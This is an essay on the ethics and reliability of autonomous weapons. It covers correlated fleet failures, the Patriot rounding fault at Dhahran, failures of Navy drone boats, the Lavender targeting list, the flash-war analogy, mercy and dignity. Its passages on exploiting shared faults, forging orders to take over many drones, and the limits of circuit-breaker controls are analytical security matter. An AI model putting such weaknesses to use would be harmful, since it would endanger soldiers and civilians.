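Suppose an army sends out *N* weapons, each with the same probability *p* of failing during an operation. The average number of failures is *Np* whether or not the failures are correlated, but correlation changes the spread around that average. The variance measures this spread, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical departure from the average.

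Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The variance for one weapon is then *p*(1 − *p*). If the weapons fail independently, their variances simply add up to *Np*(1 − *p*). If they tend to fail together, every pair adds something more. Let *r* be the correlation between any two weapons, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. Each weapon has *N* − 1 partners, and each partner adds *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The total is:

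variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

If 1,000 drones each have a 1% chance of failing in an operation, an average of 10 will fail, however correlated their failures are. But the correlation greatly affects how much the number of failures varies from one operation to the next.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that a second drone fails if one has failed | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
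|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.1 | about 11% | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | about 99 |

When the drones fail independently, between 4 and 16 of them fail in nearly every operation. When the correlation is 1, no drones fail in 99 operations out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other one. The formula does not determine the exact distribution of failures for correlations between 0 and 1. A correlation of 0.1 could arise, for example, if some shared condition made the whole fleet succeed or fail together in a tenth of operations, and drones failed independently in the rest. All 1,000 drones would then fail in about one operation in a thousand. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation ten times larger, because it applies to almost half a million pairs of drones.

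For the people wrongly attacked, all three cases are arguably equally bad, since over enough operations the totals come out the same. But armed forces can plan for ten failures and replace ten drones, while a thousand failures at once could leave a coast undefended or start a war. High correlation also makes a good record less reassuring. With a correlation of 1, the fleet has a 60% chance of completing its first 50 operations without a failure. However, nobody could overlook a failure of the entire fleet, so commanders would probably ground it, whereas ten wrong attacks in every operation might come to seem a normal part of war.

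These numbers are invented. For a real weapon, the correlation would be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how often different units encounter the same trigger at the same time, as well as on whether they share a fault.

### Damage potential and mass fratricide

The formula gives the number of weapons that fail, but not how much harm each one does. For that, Scharre uses damage potential, which depends on warhead size, the kind of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a correction takes.

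He compares four weapons for destroying radars, two of them hypothetical, that could all use the same sensor and targeting software. Suppose that software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM, a missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so a friendly radar is in danger only if it is in view during that time. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is much more likely to find a friendly radar, but it can destroy only one. A drone that carries several missiles and asks a human controller to approve each target would be about as limited as the HARM, because the controller could stop after the first bad shot. The same drone without the approval step could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and attack friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

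Scharre then adds up the damage potential of every weapon of one type operating at the same time, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. A rough estimate is the number of units multiplied by their rate of fire and by the minutes until someone corrects them. If 50 units each fired once every 5 minutes and it took 10 minutes to stop them, they would fire 50 × 1/5 × 10 = 100 shots. Stopping them in 2 minutes would reduce the total to 20. If each unit carried a single warhead, the total couldn't exceed 50, however long the delay. The estimate is close to a worst case because it assumes all 50 units fail together and always have something to shoot at.

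Fratricide is the military word for killing one's own side. Scharre describes a hypothetical extreme he calls mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces. He thinks a whole fleet failing at once could be catastrophic, even if an autonomous weapon failed less often than one under human control.

A weapon that ignores commands can also disrupt an army without firing at anyone. Scharre credits UNIDIR researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog and observing that a few of them scattered around could close off an area much as a minefield does.

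### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991 is a good test of the idea that a shared fault leads to a shared disaster, because investigators quantified the fault almost exactly. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, explains how the fault arose.

When a Patriot's radar detected something that moved like a Scud missile, the software calculated where the object should appear next and examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the software confirmed it as a Scud. The calculation used the object's velocity and the time since the last detection. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer converted the count into seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1.

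The number 0.1 has no exact binary form because its digits go on forever, as those of one third do in decimal. The Patriot's computer stored numbers in registers of 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, so its value for 0.1 was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 360,000 / 2²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds, the figure in GAO's report.

According to GAO, the gate shifted by about 7 metres after one hour of running, 55 metres after eight, 137 metres after 20 and 687 metres after 100. The last figure implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second, but at the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. At either speed, the battery would already have lost its target, which GAO estimated would happen after about 20 hours.

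The Patriot's clock had always been slightly off, but an incomplete software improvement made that error dangerous. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. He found that programmers had earlier added a more accurate time conversion to help the Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles, but had not put it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the error no longer cancelled.

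Other Patriot batteries had the same fault. Israeli crews found the drift in theirs, and on February 11 the US office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. Six batteries protected the airfields and seaports of Dhahran. GAO traces the disaster on February 25 to one of them, Alpha Battery, which had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting a Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, so the gate of a battery restarted an hour earlier would have been off by only a few metres.

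The batteries shared the same fault, but each had its own clock and running time. Whether copies of the same software fail at the same time therefore depends on what triggers the fault as well as on the fault itself. But batteries in fixed positions under a steady missile threat all have reason to keep running, and if several had gone 100 hours without a restart, a single volley could have got past all of them.

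*Machine Failing* says the fix existed but had low priority. GAO is somewhat less critical of the Army. It reports that officials confirmed the Israeli finding and released corrected software on February 16, but that the software reached Dhahran only on February 26, the day after the attack, because wartime transport was hard to arrange. It is more damaging that the Patriot office warned users on February 21 that very long running times could shift the gate, without saying how long was too long. Officials already had the data from which GAO later worked out the 20-hour limit, and an instruction to restart every few hours would have needed no new software.

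A working clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because Skeel notes serious doubts about how well Patriots could hit Scuds.

### Aircraft and boats that failed together

Scharre reports that eight F-22s, which are crewed American fighters, lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and that the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The planes shared both the fault and the event that triggered it. Scharre's source is a retired Air Force major general who described the incident on CNN in February 2007.

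Testing had not revealed how the F-22's software would react to the date line, though everyone knew where the line was. The aircraft were travelling together, so they all met the trigger at about the same time, and the correlation between their failures was close to 1. Having a different pilot in each aircraft did not make the computers any more varied. The F-22s were piloted and attacked nothing, so the episode can't be used to estimate how often autonomous weapons choose the wrong target.

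A reported failure of US Navy drone boats in May 2025 comes closer to the weapons at issue. The boats ran Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril that can direct many uncrewed vehicles at once. The Wall Street Journal first reported the failure that November. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal as saying that the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They drifted in the way of other vessels, and crews worked through the night to tow them in, finishing at 9 a.m. Thirty was the number the Navy meant to launch, and The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, also citing the Journal, reports that over a dozen stopped.

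Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that without an immediate correction there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life." They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril does not dispute that boats stopped. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports the company's explanation that a software fault forced crews to tow "several" vessels to shore and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed. Anduril argues that large exercises, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place for such problems to appear. It describes the publicised failures as a small part of the thousands of tests it runs every year and acknowledges that it fails a lot.

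That is a fair defence of testing, and it is far better to find a fault in a trial than in a battle. But the number of other tests does not resolve the worry about scale, because a thousand successful flights by single drones are little evidence of what will stop a dozen boats together. Anduril's explanation also leaves it unclear whether every boat had the same fault or all of them received one bad input from a shared source. Either failure would look the same to an observer, but engineers would have to fix different things.

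The boats failed in a mild way, since designers usually want a machine to idle when it is uncertain. But a stopped boat can still be dangerous. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* carries a Reuters report of a later test off California, in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In a war, a dozen boats stopping at once would also leave a gap for the enemy. Designers who make every copy stop when uncertain reduce the risk of mass fratricide but increase the risk that the whole fleet stops when it is needed.

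An enemy who knows of a shared fault, such as a paint pattern that fools a recogniser, can trigger it in many copies at once. Hacking raises the same concern. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* compares what a hacker could do to three kinds of aircraft. A flaw in a modern fighter's software might keep it on the ground, but a hacker would struggle to take control with a pilot on board. The hacker would have to reproduce the pilot's controls to take over a remotely piloted drone, but would only have to alter the general orders of a more autonomous one, because it carries out the details itself. If a thousand drones accept orders in the same form, one successful forgery might work on all of them.

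### Lavender: a low error rate and a long list

Sometimes the harm comes from scale. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an account by Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the military relied on it while knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the tool as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

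If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The officers described Lavender as a decision-support system, so the number of people wrongly attacked would depend on how many of the names the military acted on and how many mistakes its officers caught first.

The system could produce such a total without malfunctioning. If the errors were independent of each other, the standard deviation would be about 58, so the number of wrong names would almost certainly lie between 3,500 and 3,900. Officers who believed the 10% figure would have known roughly how many people the list had wrongly marked, but not which ones. That makes the harm harder to excuse as an accident than a failure that surprises everyone, as the F-22's did.

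The errors may well have been correlated. If a system treated a phone once used by a fighter as evidence against whoever has it now, it would make the same mistake about a whole group of people who bought phones second-hand. The error rate in one neighbourhood or occupation can therefore be much higher than the 10% average.

Comparing the software's error rate with that of human analysts is right for any one name, but the total number of mistakes also depends on how many names are produced. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that analysts working by hand are wrong 15% of the time but can produce only 1,000 names in the period. They wrongly mark 150 people. Software that is wrong 10% of the time but produces 37,000 names wrongly marks 3,700, nearly 25 times as many. An army doesn't have to act on all 37,000 names, and it could use better software to produce the same 1,000 names with fewer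 errors. Whether it would depends on why it bought the software, and speed is often a large part of the reason.

Errors in a target list, unlike those in a salvo, need not become attacks within minutes. This gives people time to check names, remove a whole category after discovering a bad rule, or stop using the list. But the extra time doesn't help anyone on the list if officers approve names as fast as the software produces them.

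### When systems set each other off

On May 6, 2010, an automated stock trade interacted with the programs of high-frequency traders, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Defense One uses this "flash crash" as an analogy for what might happen if many autonomous weapons interacted at high speed, with a "flash war" as the worst outcome.

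In a cascade of this kind, a program that sells when prices fall pushes them lower, which leads other programs to sell. This can happen even if no program contains an error by its owner's standards and the programs aren't copies of each other. With weapons, one side's drone boat might turn sharply to avoid a collision. The other side's system could classify the turn as the start of an attack and fire a warning shot, which the first side's boats could classify as hostile fire and return. The two sides would be exchanging fire before any officer had read the first alert.

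Whether such an exchange dies out depends on *R*, the average number of further shots that one shot sets off. If *R* is below 1, the expected total from a single shot is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*). That comes to 2 shots if *R* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 20 if it is 0.95. Once *R* exceeds 1, the exchange can keep growing until someone intervenes or the ammunition runs out. Two forces could therefore patrol near each other for months with only small incidents, then have a very large one after a modest change in their settings or the number of boats. This model is simplified, but it explains why a quiet period is weak evidence that a combination of systems is safe.

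Testing each weapon separately will not reveal *R*, because *R* also depends on the enemy's weapons, which the enemy will not provide for testing.

After the flash crash, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices plunge. Defense One proposes a military equivalent, in which people can stop an autonomous system when it begins to fail. The analogy is weakest here, because an exchange can halt every trader at once and nobody loses by waiting for the market to reopen, but no one can halt both sides in a battle. A commander who stops his own weapons has to trust the enemy to do the same and not use the pause to attack. A stop command also needs a working radio link and a machine that still responds to it, as Defense One acknowledges. Opponents could agree in advance on distances to keep or ways to signal a mistake, which would lower *R* without requiring either side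 to stop first.

### Repairs spread too, and so do human mistakes

Defenders of automated weapons have a good reply to the worry about shared faults. Once engineers have corrected one copy, they can correct all of them, and the corrections last. An army that discovers a bad habit among its soldiers, by contrast, has to retrain thousands of people and start again with the next recruits.

An accident with a different set of drone boats, in June 2025, supports part of this. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the account in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An operator on a dock accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock on one boat, which was running software from L3Harris, another contractor. The boat's autonomy mode came on while it was under tow. It sped off and capsized the vessel towing it, and the captain went into the water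 but escaped serious injury. Although the accident involved only one drone boat, many were then given a physical button to block such accidental commands and a clearer display of their current mode. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons.

The weakness of the reply is that engineers have to notice a fault, understand it, correct it and deliver the correction before it does its harm. They may have time when the fault concerns a name on a list, but not when 50 drones are already in the air. The repair then protects only the next people in danger. During the 1991 war the Army changed the Patriot's software six times, which was quick, but each installation put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two, and the one needed at Dhahran arrived a day late. Sending updates by radio would be faster, but it would also give an attacker or a careless programmer a way to reach every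 copy at once. A repair can also make a fault worse. Skeel found that a partial repair had turned a harmless rounding error into a dangerous one.

The other main reply is that people do not fail independently either. Scharre's case depends heavily on the claim that their failures are nearly independent. He argues that different people in the same situation may reach different conclusions, and that thousands of them across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

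This is convincing for individual slips, such as misreading a dial. But armies work hard to make soldiers behave alike. They give them the same training, intelligence reports and orders, and an error in any of these reaches everyone. A different Patriot crew with the same training might well have fired at the Tornado in 2003 too. When Ramos gave his platoon permission to fire in Afghanistan, his men shot at the wrong location together.

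Dhahran is an example at a higher level. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. That one decision left every American battery without detailed data on its performance. The vague warning of February 21 also went to users everywhere. In the formula, *r* for human decisions is well above 0 whenever they come from the same headquarters.

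The correlation between people's errors is still rarely 1. People given an order may notice that it makes no sense where they are, carry it out slowly, or refuse, while identical software given identical inputs will normally respond identically. Comparing copies of the system with one another could not have revealed the drift at Dhahran, since they all had the same fault. It came to light because Israeli commanders judged the same risk differently and attached recorders to their Patriots.

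Armed forces could introduce some of that variety on purpose, by buying from more than one supplier, for example, or updating a fleet in stages. Both would make the weapons less likely to fail together, but only to the extent that the versions differ. Each version also needs its own tests and repairs. If half the drones stay on the old software for a month, a fault in the new version can't disable all of them, but that half keeps whatever faults the update was meant to remove.

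## Mercy: sparing someone who may lawfully be killed

The objection from mercy applies even to a weapon that works perfectly, unlike worries about opacity and scale, which concern weapons that go wrong. Such a weapon could correctly identify an enemy soldier and lawfully kill him where a person might have let him live.

Mercy here means sparing someone, for that person's own sake, when the law permits harming them. A soldier who takes a surrendering man prisoner is not being merciful in this sense, however kindly he does it, because the law already forbids killing anyone hors de combat. A sniper who lets a scout walk past so that he can shoot the officer behind him is not being merciful either, because he spares the scout only for a tactical advantage.

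Mercy also differs from correcting a mistake. Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* describes an American drone crew watching four figures on a hill at 2 a.m., from about 7,500 miles away. No coalition soldiers had reported being there, so the crew took the men for insurgents and began the ten-minute missile launch sequence. Then Sullivan, who had ordered the countdown, noticed that two of them were doing sit-ups and push-ups. He had watched small Taliban units for years and did not expect them to exercise, and commanders on the ground checked again with their field units. Sullivan paused because he doubted who the men were, whereas mercy would have meant holding fire even if he had been sure they were insurgents.

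Compassion often prompts mercy, but a person can feel compassion and still let the killing go ahead. In the First World War the poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. He handed his rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the German.

### The trousers, the cigarette and the girl with the goats

Orwell (1943), in *Looking back on the Spanish war*, describes lying in a ditch near Huesca about a hundred yards from the enemy's trench. Some aeroplanes came over, and a man jumped out of the trench and ran along the top, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admits he was a poor shot and was thinking mostly about getting back to his own lines while the enemy watched the planes. But he says the trousers were part of the reason, because a man in that state "is visibly a fellow-creature, similar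 to yourself".

Orwell could lawfully have shot the man, a soldier who was probably carrying a message to an officer and was neither wounded nor surrendering. Mercy was one of his several motives for holding fire, and he did not think the incident proved very much.

Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, is a clearer case. From a well-hidden position, he watched Austrian soldiers drinking their morning coffee and took aim at a young officer. The officer then lit a cigarette, and Lussu found that he wanted one too. He believed in the war and thought it was his duty to fire, but he didn't, because he decided that shooting one unsuspecting man would be murder. His corporal also refused to shoot. Lussu was well hidden and had plenty of time, so neither fear nor haste explains his decision.

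The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses these as cases of the "naked soldier", a man whose enemies may lawfully kill him but who for the moment looks like anyone else. Walzer thinks the killing would be justified, and he treats the refusals to fire as admirable acts of mercy that go beyond duty.

The case of the girl in Scharre (2018), *Army of None*, is harder to classify. Scharre was in a US Army Ranger sniper team on an exposed mountaintop near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of five or six came out of the nearby village with a couple of goats and walked a wide circle around the team, watching them. They later realised that the chirping they had heard was her radio and that she had been reporting on them. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. When the team discussed how to handle a similar situation in future, they talked about catching the person and searching for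 a radio, but nobody suggested shooting.

Scharre thinks shooting her would have been lawful, because the law of war sets no minimum age for combatants and she was scouting for the enemy. That depends partly on what the team knew at the time. Additional Protocol I requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and there is a lot of doubt about a child walking past with goats until someone identifies her radio. The law therefore required the team to hold fire unless they knew about the radio, in which case, on Scharre's reading, they could lawfully shoot and had only moral reasons not to.

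But sparing the girl may not have been mercy. Scharre says it would have been wrong to kill her, since she knew no better and someone had pressed her into it. If that is right, the soldiers owed her their restraint, and sparing her was closer to justice than to generosity. Her case is the best evidence that some lawful killings are wrong, but it is a doubtful example of mercy. Lussu's decision to spare the officer is a clear example of mercy, but it is weaker evidence that lawful killings can be wrong, since many people would say he could have shot the officer without doing wrong.

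Scharre also says that a machine programmed to comply with the law of war would have killed the girl, but this does not follow, because the law permits attacks on combatants without requiring them. A machine that never fired at anyone would also comply. To kill the girl, the machine would need a second instruction, to attack whenever the law allows it. Armies might well want that instruction, but someone would have to choose to give it.

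### Can anyone complain of not receiving mercy?

Some opponents of automated weapons argue that soldiers should sometimes spare people they may lawfully kill, and that recognising when to do so requires understanding reasons that no rule lists in advance. They argue that machines lack this understanding, so letting machines decide when to fire removes mercy from the decision.

One reply to the opening claim is that nobody has a right to mercy. If sparing Lussu's officer was a gift, a machine that shot him would have denied him nothing he could demand. Heller, a professor of international law, adds in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the law of war does not require soldiers to spare a combatant they may lawfully target. He is answering writers who say that the law itself requires compassion, and on that point he seems to be right.

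Heller also doubts that mercy towards combatants is always good. During the Second World War, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy saw a German wandering in the open, enjoying the spring weather. They argued over whether to shoot him and decided to frighten him away instead. Their sergeant was annoyed because the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller points out that the man might have gone on to kill prisoners or murder Jews, and that an army whose soldiers regularly refused to shoot would lose, which would be a disaster if it were defending its country from aggression.

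The sergeant's objection is the more serious one, because other people suffer the consequences of a soldier's generosity. The man's possible future crimes are a weaker objection, since the law forbids killing a soldier who lies wounded, even though he too may recover and commit atrocities. Heller's point about losing the war applies only to mercy on a large scale. Alex Leveringhaus, the philosopher Heller is criticising, accepts that mercy can be wrong, for instance towards a militia about to commit a massacre.

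A practice can be worth keeping even if nobody has a right to benefit from it. No convict has a right to a pardon, but a country that abolished pardons would lose its means of dealing with sentences that are lawful yet too harsh. An army that made mercy impossible would suffer a similar loss. This objection to automated weapons is easier to outweigh than the claim that they violate someone's rights.

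### Building a machine that holds fire

Rules can require some of what merciful people do. In the American Civil War, the Union Army's code told soldiers not to fire on enemy sentries except to drive them in, which set a rule for one kind of naked-soldier case. Walzer observes that such limits have not lasted, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army, while the weaker side depends on ambush and surprise.

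The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposes building restraint into the weapon. As Heller describes the design, the machine stores the law of war as constraints that persist across all missions, and changing them would require special permission from two people. The machine would not attack any target it had identified as civilian, even if a commander ordered it to. Arkin also argues that engineers can build robots without the emotions that cloud judgment, such as anger and frustration. Such a robot would not act out of revenge. It also need not fear for its survival, so its designers could have it wait in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot first.

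This could be a large improvement for civilians. Soldiers can disobey an unlawful order to kill civilians, but Heller argues that they are far more likely to obey. He cites a monitoring project that listed 20 conflicts in which armed groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Arkin's constraints would help only if the two people authorized to change them were not planning the massacre. The constraints also would not protect anyone the machine misclassified, as the Patriot battery misclassified the Tornado.

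Mercy, though, means sparing someone the law of war does not protect, so obeying that law is not mercy. Engineers could go further and add a rule such as "never fire on a child". That rule would have saved the girl in Afghanistan if the sensors could judge her age. But no engineer would have thought to add a rule for a man who is holding up his trousers, or one who has just lit a cigarette. A rule for the man with the cigarette would also have been too broad, because it would have protected every Austrian soldier who smoked.

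In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) turn this difficulty into a general objection. Many philosophers doubt that any finite list of principles can determine what is right in every situation. Even those who believe in moral rules usually accept that people need judgment to apply them. For example, someone applying the rule "spare children forced to help the enemy" has to decide what counts as force, and whether a boy of 16 with a mortar counts as a child.

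Enemies could also exploit a rule that is published or discoverable. If they learned that a drone never fires on children, they could send more children to scout. Soldiers' mercy is harder to exploit because nobody can count on it. Lussu's decision spared one officer on one morning, but a rule in the software would apply in every copy of the weapon. Heller's worry about too much mercy seems far-fetched for human armies, but it would then be a real problem for whoever wrote the rule.

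### What a language model's good answers would show

The argument that no machine can grasp these reasons because no rule lists them was more convincing when people imagined machines working through a list of rules. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from vast amounts of human writing and can respond to situations that nobody listed for it. Given Scharre's story, such a model can explain why soldiers should not shoot the child, citing her age, her ignorance and the option of searching her.

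A good answer of this kind is some evidence that a model can pick out moral reasons, but how strong the evidence is depends on the test. Orwell's and Scharre's stories are well known, so a model may be repeating a verdict from its training data. A better experiment would use new cases in pairs. In one pair the tester would change something that matters, such as making the scout 26 instead of six, and the verdict should change. In another the tester would change only the order of the facts or the wording, such as asking "Should they hold fire?" instead of "Should they shoot?", and the verdict should stay the same.

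The test also needs cases in which sparing the enemy is wrong. Suppose soldiers should hold fire in 50 of 100 stories and shoot to protect someone in the other 50. A model that always recommends holding fire will get every case of mercy right, but it will score only 50% overall because its advice is wrong whenever someone needs protection.

Even a model that passed would have had a lot of help, because a written story has already picked out the details that matter. The model reads "a girl of five or six" and "two goats", whereas a drone might detect a radio signal and a small warm shape moving in a curve with two smaller ones behind it. Orwell's mercy depended on noticing the trousers, and a written test doesn't check whether a model would notice such a detail. It also leaves out time pressure and an enemy who is trying to deceive the machine.

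A weapon would also have to act on the model's judgment. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as involving being moved to act as well as having a belief. A model that writes "hold fire" has only produced a sentence, and whether the weapon then holds fire depends on how engineers have connected the model to it and what other goals they have given the system.

Some writers think no test could show that a machine has moral understanding. In a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), edited by Bächle and Bareis, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that AI is incapable of the understanding that moral meaning depends on. She thinks people are moral agents because they live among others who can be hurt as they can, and who hold them responsible. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), Jenkins and Purves also find it plausible that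 robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that human moral decisions require.

If understanding requires being vulnerable oneself, neither a perfect score nor a poor one is evidence of whether a system understands. Better software therefore can't refute Schwarz's position, but the position also can't be used to predict whether the software will shoot the girl. That depends on how reliably the system responds to the right features in unfamiliar situations, which experiments can measure whatever one thinks about empathy. A system that did fairly well might be useful without being trusted to fire. It could warn an operator that a target may be a child and prompt a second look.

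### Acting for the right reason

Purves and colleagues argue that even if a machine spared everyone a merciful soldier would spare, something would still be missing, because it matters why an agent acts as well as what it does. They imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war against a country where its members live so that he can kill them lawfully. He obeys every rule and attacks only legitimate targets. Most people would still object to sending him. Another soldier would have killed the same people, so the objection must concern his motive.

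Because a machine does not hate anyone, Purves and colleagues compare it more closely to a sociopathic soldier, who follows the rules but gives no weight to the fact that he is killing people. They think it would be wrong to fight wars with large numbers of such soldiers as a matter of policy. They argue that a machine resembles him because it cannot take anything as a reason in the way a person can. If so, a drone with a rule against shooting children may spare a girl, but not for her sake, and any mercy belongs to the people who wrote the rule without ever seeing her.

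Heller would reject the comparison. He argues that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people gave them and decide nothing themselves, so when one kills, a human has decided to kill. On this view, a drone no more needs a good motive than a bullet does, and the motives to examine are those of its programmers and commanders.

This works well for a missile that someone fires at a particular ship, but less well for a weapon that searches a valley for hours, because the people who chose its rules had no view about the individual it finds. Purves and colleagues draw a similar line between an ordinary landmine, which does not choose its victims, and a hypothetical mine that does. They do not conclude that the ordinary mine is better, since a mine that could tell soldiers from farmers would be a moral improvement in that respect. They also accept in general that their objection could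 be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

The girl would presumably not care why the drone left her alone. A person being targeted is better off with a reliable rule than with a well-meaning soldier who shoots anyway. Motives matter more in cases that the rule's writers missed, because a soldier who cares about the people in front of him might notice a reason to spare them that nobody told him to look for.

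They may also affect how willingly an army kills. Schwarz criticises the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who sees an advantage in handing some decisions to "a morally discerning but morally conscienceless machine", because this spares soldiers the burden of choosing whom to kill. Soldiers do suffer from that burden, but it also stopped Lussu, who would have had to shoot the man himself.

### How much mercy is there to lose?

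Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, thinks clearly and controls their anger. Most modern killing, he says, happens at a distance. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet or a soldier firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away never sees the victim, and a drone operator sees little more than smudges on a screen. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher asks whether bombing a city is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander could in principle be merciful, if there is no real hope that he will be.

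This argument is persuasive for bombers and long-range rockets, whose crews were unlikely to show much mercy, so little is lost by replacing them with software. It is weaker for drones. Sullivan's crew could make out push-ups from the other side of the world, and an operator who can see that much can sometimes see the kind of detail that helped persuade Orwell not to shoot.

Heller also cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50% for Afghanistan alone. Compassion does not prevent these deaths, because the soldier believes he is shooting at a fighter. If the 70% estimate is right, a weapon that halved such errors would prevent 35 of every 100 civilian deaths, and soldiers' mercy would have to save a great many people to match that. But nobody has shown that autonomous weapons would halve these errors, and brittle target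 recognisers could just as well increase them. The estimates also cover civilians killed by mistake, not the correctly identified people whom soldiers might spare out of mercy.

On mercy towards combatants, Heller relies on figures from the Vietnam War which indicate that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. Soldiers in a firefight are shooting at people who shoot back, so these figures are weak evidence of how soldiers treat a naked soldier, such as the officer Lussu saw smoking. The remaining 10% can't all be counted as merciful, since some will have frozen or had nothing to aim at. Orwell thought that incidents like his happened all the time in every war, but that was only his impression, and the published stories come from people who found them worth telling. Nobody seems to know how often soldiers spare an enemy they could have killed.

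People can also show mercy before they launch a weapon. A commander may decide not to send it near a village, or may restrict it to attacking vehicles. But decisions made in advance can protect only kinds of people and places. To spare an individual for something he is doing at that moment, someone has to see him and still be able to stop the attack. Semi-autonomous weapons allow this if the picture is good enough and the operator has time to look at it. The question of mercy doesn't arise for a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles, because there is nobody to spare.

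A weapon's physical design, as well as its software, limits its options for mercy. The British soldiers at Anzio scared the German away, and Scharre's team planned to search the next person who came to look at them. Both groups found an alternative to killing the person or ignoring the danger. A drone that attacks by blowing itself up can only strike or fly on, so it would have fewer ways to be merciful than a soldier even if its moral judgment were perfect.

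## Dignity: whether being killed by a machine's decision is a distinct wrong

Nobody has a right to mercy, so killing people with a weapon incapable of it doesn't deny them anything they could demand. The objection from dignity is stronger. On this view, even an enemy soldier who is a lawful target has a claim on the people who kill him, and they violate it if they leave the decision to a machine. If that is right, using autonomous weapons wrongs even their intended targets, and that wrong is harder to outweigh than the loss of a chance of mercy.

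### Three meanings of the word

Dignity can mean a status that every person has simply by being a person. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights bases human rights on it, and the German constitution calls it inviolable. It can also mean freedom from degrading treatment, such as torture or public humiliation. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, uses the example of concentration camps to show how the two senses differ. The guards took away the prisoners' dignity in the second sense by degrading them, but the prisoners were still people of equal worth, which is why the treatment was wrong.

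In the debate about weapons, dignity often has the narrower meaning of being recognised by whoever decides to kill. Someone who decides to kill a man recognises him in this sense by taking into account that a human life is at stake, whether or not the man ever finds out.

A victim has the status of dignity whether a rifleman or a robot kills him, so this status alone does not show which weapons are wrong. The dispute is over what it requires of the people who use force.

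### What Heyns, Asaro and Sparrow argue

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's investigator of unlawful killings when he raised the question in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, gives the argument in full. He assumes that the machine can pick lawful targets as well as a person can, and asks whether it should. His reasoning has four steps:

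1. A fighter whom the law of war allows others to kill keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity.
2. Dignity entitles him to treatment as a separate and irreplaceable individual, so a human being must consider whether killing is really necessary in this case and take responsibility for it.
3. A machine cannot consider this, because it does not understand what a life is worth. The people who programmed or activated it did not consider it either, because they were deciding in advance about hypothetical situations.
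4. A fully autonomous weapon therefore kills people without the consideration they have a right to, even when it hits the right ones.

Heyns mostly uses "dignity" to mean recognition, though he also relies on the sense of status. He draws on African human rights law, which makes dignity an explicit right and protects a "dignified life" rather than mere survival. He adds that when an army uses such weapons in people's name, those people lose some dignity too, because they give up a moral choice.

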